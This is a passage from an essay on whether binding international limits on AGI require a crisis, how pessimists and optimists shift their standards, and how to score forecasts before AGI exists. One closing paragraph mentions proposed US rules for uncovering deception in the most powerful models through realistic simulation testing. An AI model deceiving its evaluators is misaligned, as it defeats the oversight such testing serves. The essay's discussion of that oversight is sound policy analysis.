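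Soft rules can also be combined with hard ones. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the AI Act. Wilkinson and colleagues call the code highly contested and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure, which is true of the text, but companies that ignore it must still obey the Act. International banking rules are a more encouraging precedent. The Basel III standards are not a treaty, but countries write them into their own laws, and they raised the capital that banks must hold, which costs banks money. A soft international standard can therefore become a demanding national law, though in this case it took the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

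### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress may require a crisis. They think binding coordination on many aspects of AI is close to impossible for now, because the United States sees no reason to accept international constraints when it can regulate its own companies if it chooses, and China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential model weights and training processes. A better-designed summit would not remove those obstacles. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a comment from the week of the Delhi summit, was also doubtful that the summit would produce a meaningful agreement, partly because the platform was too crowded.

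A crisis could help by making inaction worse than coordination. It also concentrates authority for a while, so officials can get past people who would normally block them. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had held up. They also cite the financial crisis and the 2017 WannaCry cyber-attack, after which governments strengthened their national cyber authorities.

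They add caveats that weaken the case considerably. Crises tend to produce governance of some kind, but it is not always good, and the chance passes when attention moves on. They treat COVID-19 as a cautionary tale and find that a response works best where institutions, experts and monitoring already exist.

These examples support the claim that crises help, but they are weaker evidence that a crisis is necessary, because Wilkinson and colleagues began with crises and asked what followed. Testing whether a crisis is necessary requires looking for limits that came without a disaster. Grace found several, including the biologists' moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments and the widespread avoidance of human cloning. In those cases, though, no rival power was racing to be first, and no industry the size of today's AI industry stood to lose.

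The examples also differ in what they limited. The conventions after Chernobyl dealt with safety and openness and did not cap how many reactors a country could build. Basel III is closer to what restraining AGI would require, since it restricts a profitable activity in advance.

In 2023 Soares raised a different objection, that a shock changes a society for the better only if it was nearly ready to change. He argued that COVID did not lead governments to prepare properly for pandemics because they had never been close to doing so. Habryka thought humanity might already be close to not building AGI, since not building something isn't that hard. Wilkinson and colleagues could accept Soares's point, because their advice is about getting closer to change before a shock. They want governments to draft treaties with agreed red lines in advance and to give the institutes a formal emergency mandate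 with defined triggers. In another summary of this advice, Chatham House notes that crises tend to activate existing mechanisms and seldom create new ones.

This is a better defence of the soft arrangements of 2023 to 2026 than the claim that they become binding on their own. Institutes and incident channels may do little in ordinary times but still determine what governments can do in an emergency. Washington's suspension of Anthropic's models relied on a law and an institute that already existed. MIRI's draft agreement could serve as one of the ready-made treaties.

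The summer of 2026 was a small test of the theory. Wilkinson and colleagues published in March, and the Hugging Face attack followed in July. Within about four months of the attack, governments had reached several agreements, none of them binding. The speed fits the theory, but the lack of binding agreements does not, unless the incident was too small to count. It probably was, since it seems to have done limited damage and killed nobody. But if supporters can dismiss every crisis that fails to produce limits as too small, the theory can never be proved wrong. They should say in advance how bad an incident has to be to count as a test.

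AGI poses a further difficulty because the crisis must be survivable and must happen before anyone can build dangerous AGI. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of such a crisis, a 30 percent chance that governments respond with a binding limit, and a 50 percent chance that the limit holds. The chance of getting a lasting limit this way is then 7.5 percent, and any limit reached without a crisis would add to it. Preparation could raise the last two probabilities, but nobody should want to raise the first.

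People may also get used to warnings. Soares suggested that someone who ignores a small alarm twice stops hearing it. Habryka agreed, but thought that once people can no longer ignore the danger, they overreact and want to burn everything down. The companies' conduct in 2026 does not settle whether they are getting used to warnings. OpenAI was still responding to them, since it halted work after two incidents, but each halt ended within weeks.

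### Who has moved the goalposts?

Critics say pessimists used to predict that nobody would listen, then said listening was not enough once governments listened. Yudkowsky's standard has not moved in this way. He was already writing in 2022, before any summit, that joint restraint short of a worldwide halt would only delay disaster.

Soares was open about his standard, but less helpfully, because he said in advance that he might later ask for more seriousness but not how much more. The former recruiter handled it best, by naming an argument that had failed.

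Optimists have also changed their standard for success. When the Seoul ministers' date for shared risk thresholds passed without any being set, defenders of the process pointed to the joint tests and the scientific report, which the ministers had not set out to deliver.

If an event would change your estimate, its absence must change it in the opposite direction. Suppose a pessimist thinks limits have a 10 percent chance of arriving in time, and that the thresholds had a 50 percent chance of being ready for Paris if so and a 20 percent chance otherwise. If ministers had delivered the thresholds, the pessimist's estimate should have risen to about 22 percent. Since they did not, it should fall to about 6.5 percent. Delivery had a 23 percent chance overall, and averaging the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, gives the original 10 percent. A pessimist who counts the missing thresholds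 as bad news but would have dismissed their arrival as a meaningless gesture breaks this rule, as does an optimist who would have celebrated their arrival but disregards their absence.

### Scoring "not in time" before AGI exists

The forecast that limits will not arrive in time is hard to score because nobody can see when time runs out and because, in the worst case pessimists describe, nobody would be left to record that they were right. While people are still around to keep score, the forecast can only be refuted or remain undecided, so humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about who is right.

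Nobody knows the deadline for restraining AGI, but published thresholds can partly stand in for it. When OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for hacking on 1 September 2026, no government had set a binding limit on such models. On this narrow question, the pessimists were right that limits would not come in time. No catastrophe has followed, though, which counts against anyone who thought that crossing such a line without a limit would be fatal. The same test would work for other abilities, including doing AI research without people, as long as companies don't move the thresholds first, which several have already done.

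Dated milestones are another substitute, if both sides agree beforehand on what each would mean. One such milestone is the United States and China both accepting a legal cap on training before 2030. Someone might give this a 30 percent chance if limits are going to arrive in time and a 1.5 percent chance if they are not. If it happens, the odds that limits arrive in time rise twentyfold, and a 10 percent estimate becomes 69 percent. If it does not, the estimate falls to about 7 percent. Writing down both probabilities now would commit a pessimist to a large change of mind if the cap came, and an optimist to a modest one if it did not.

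Barnett is one of the few participants to offer roughly this kind of forecast. He estimated a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, such as testing them in realistic simulations. He also wrote a public forecasting question with explicit conditions. The question covers one country and concerns testing, so even a yes would not mean that anyone had agreed to stop. But his forecast has a deadline and can be proven wrong, and the main pessimistic forecasts would be more useful if they could be proven wrong too.
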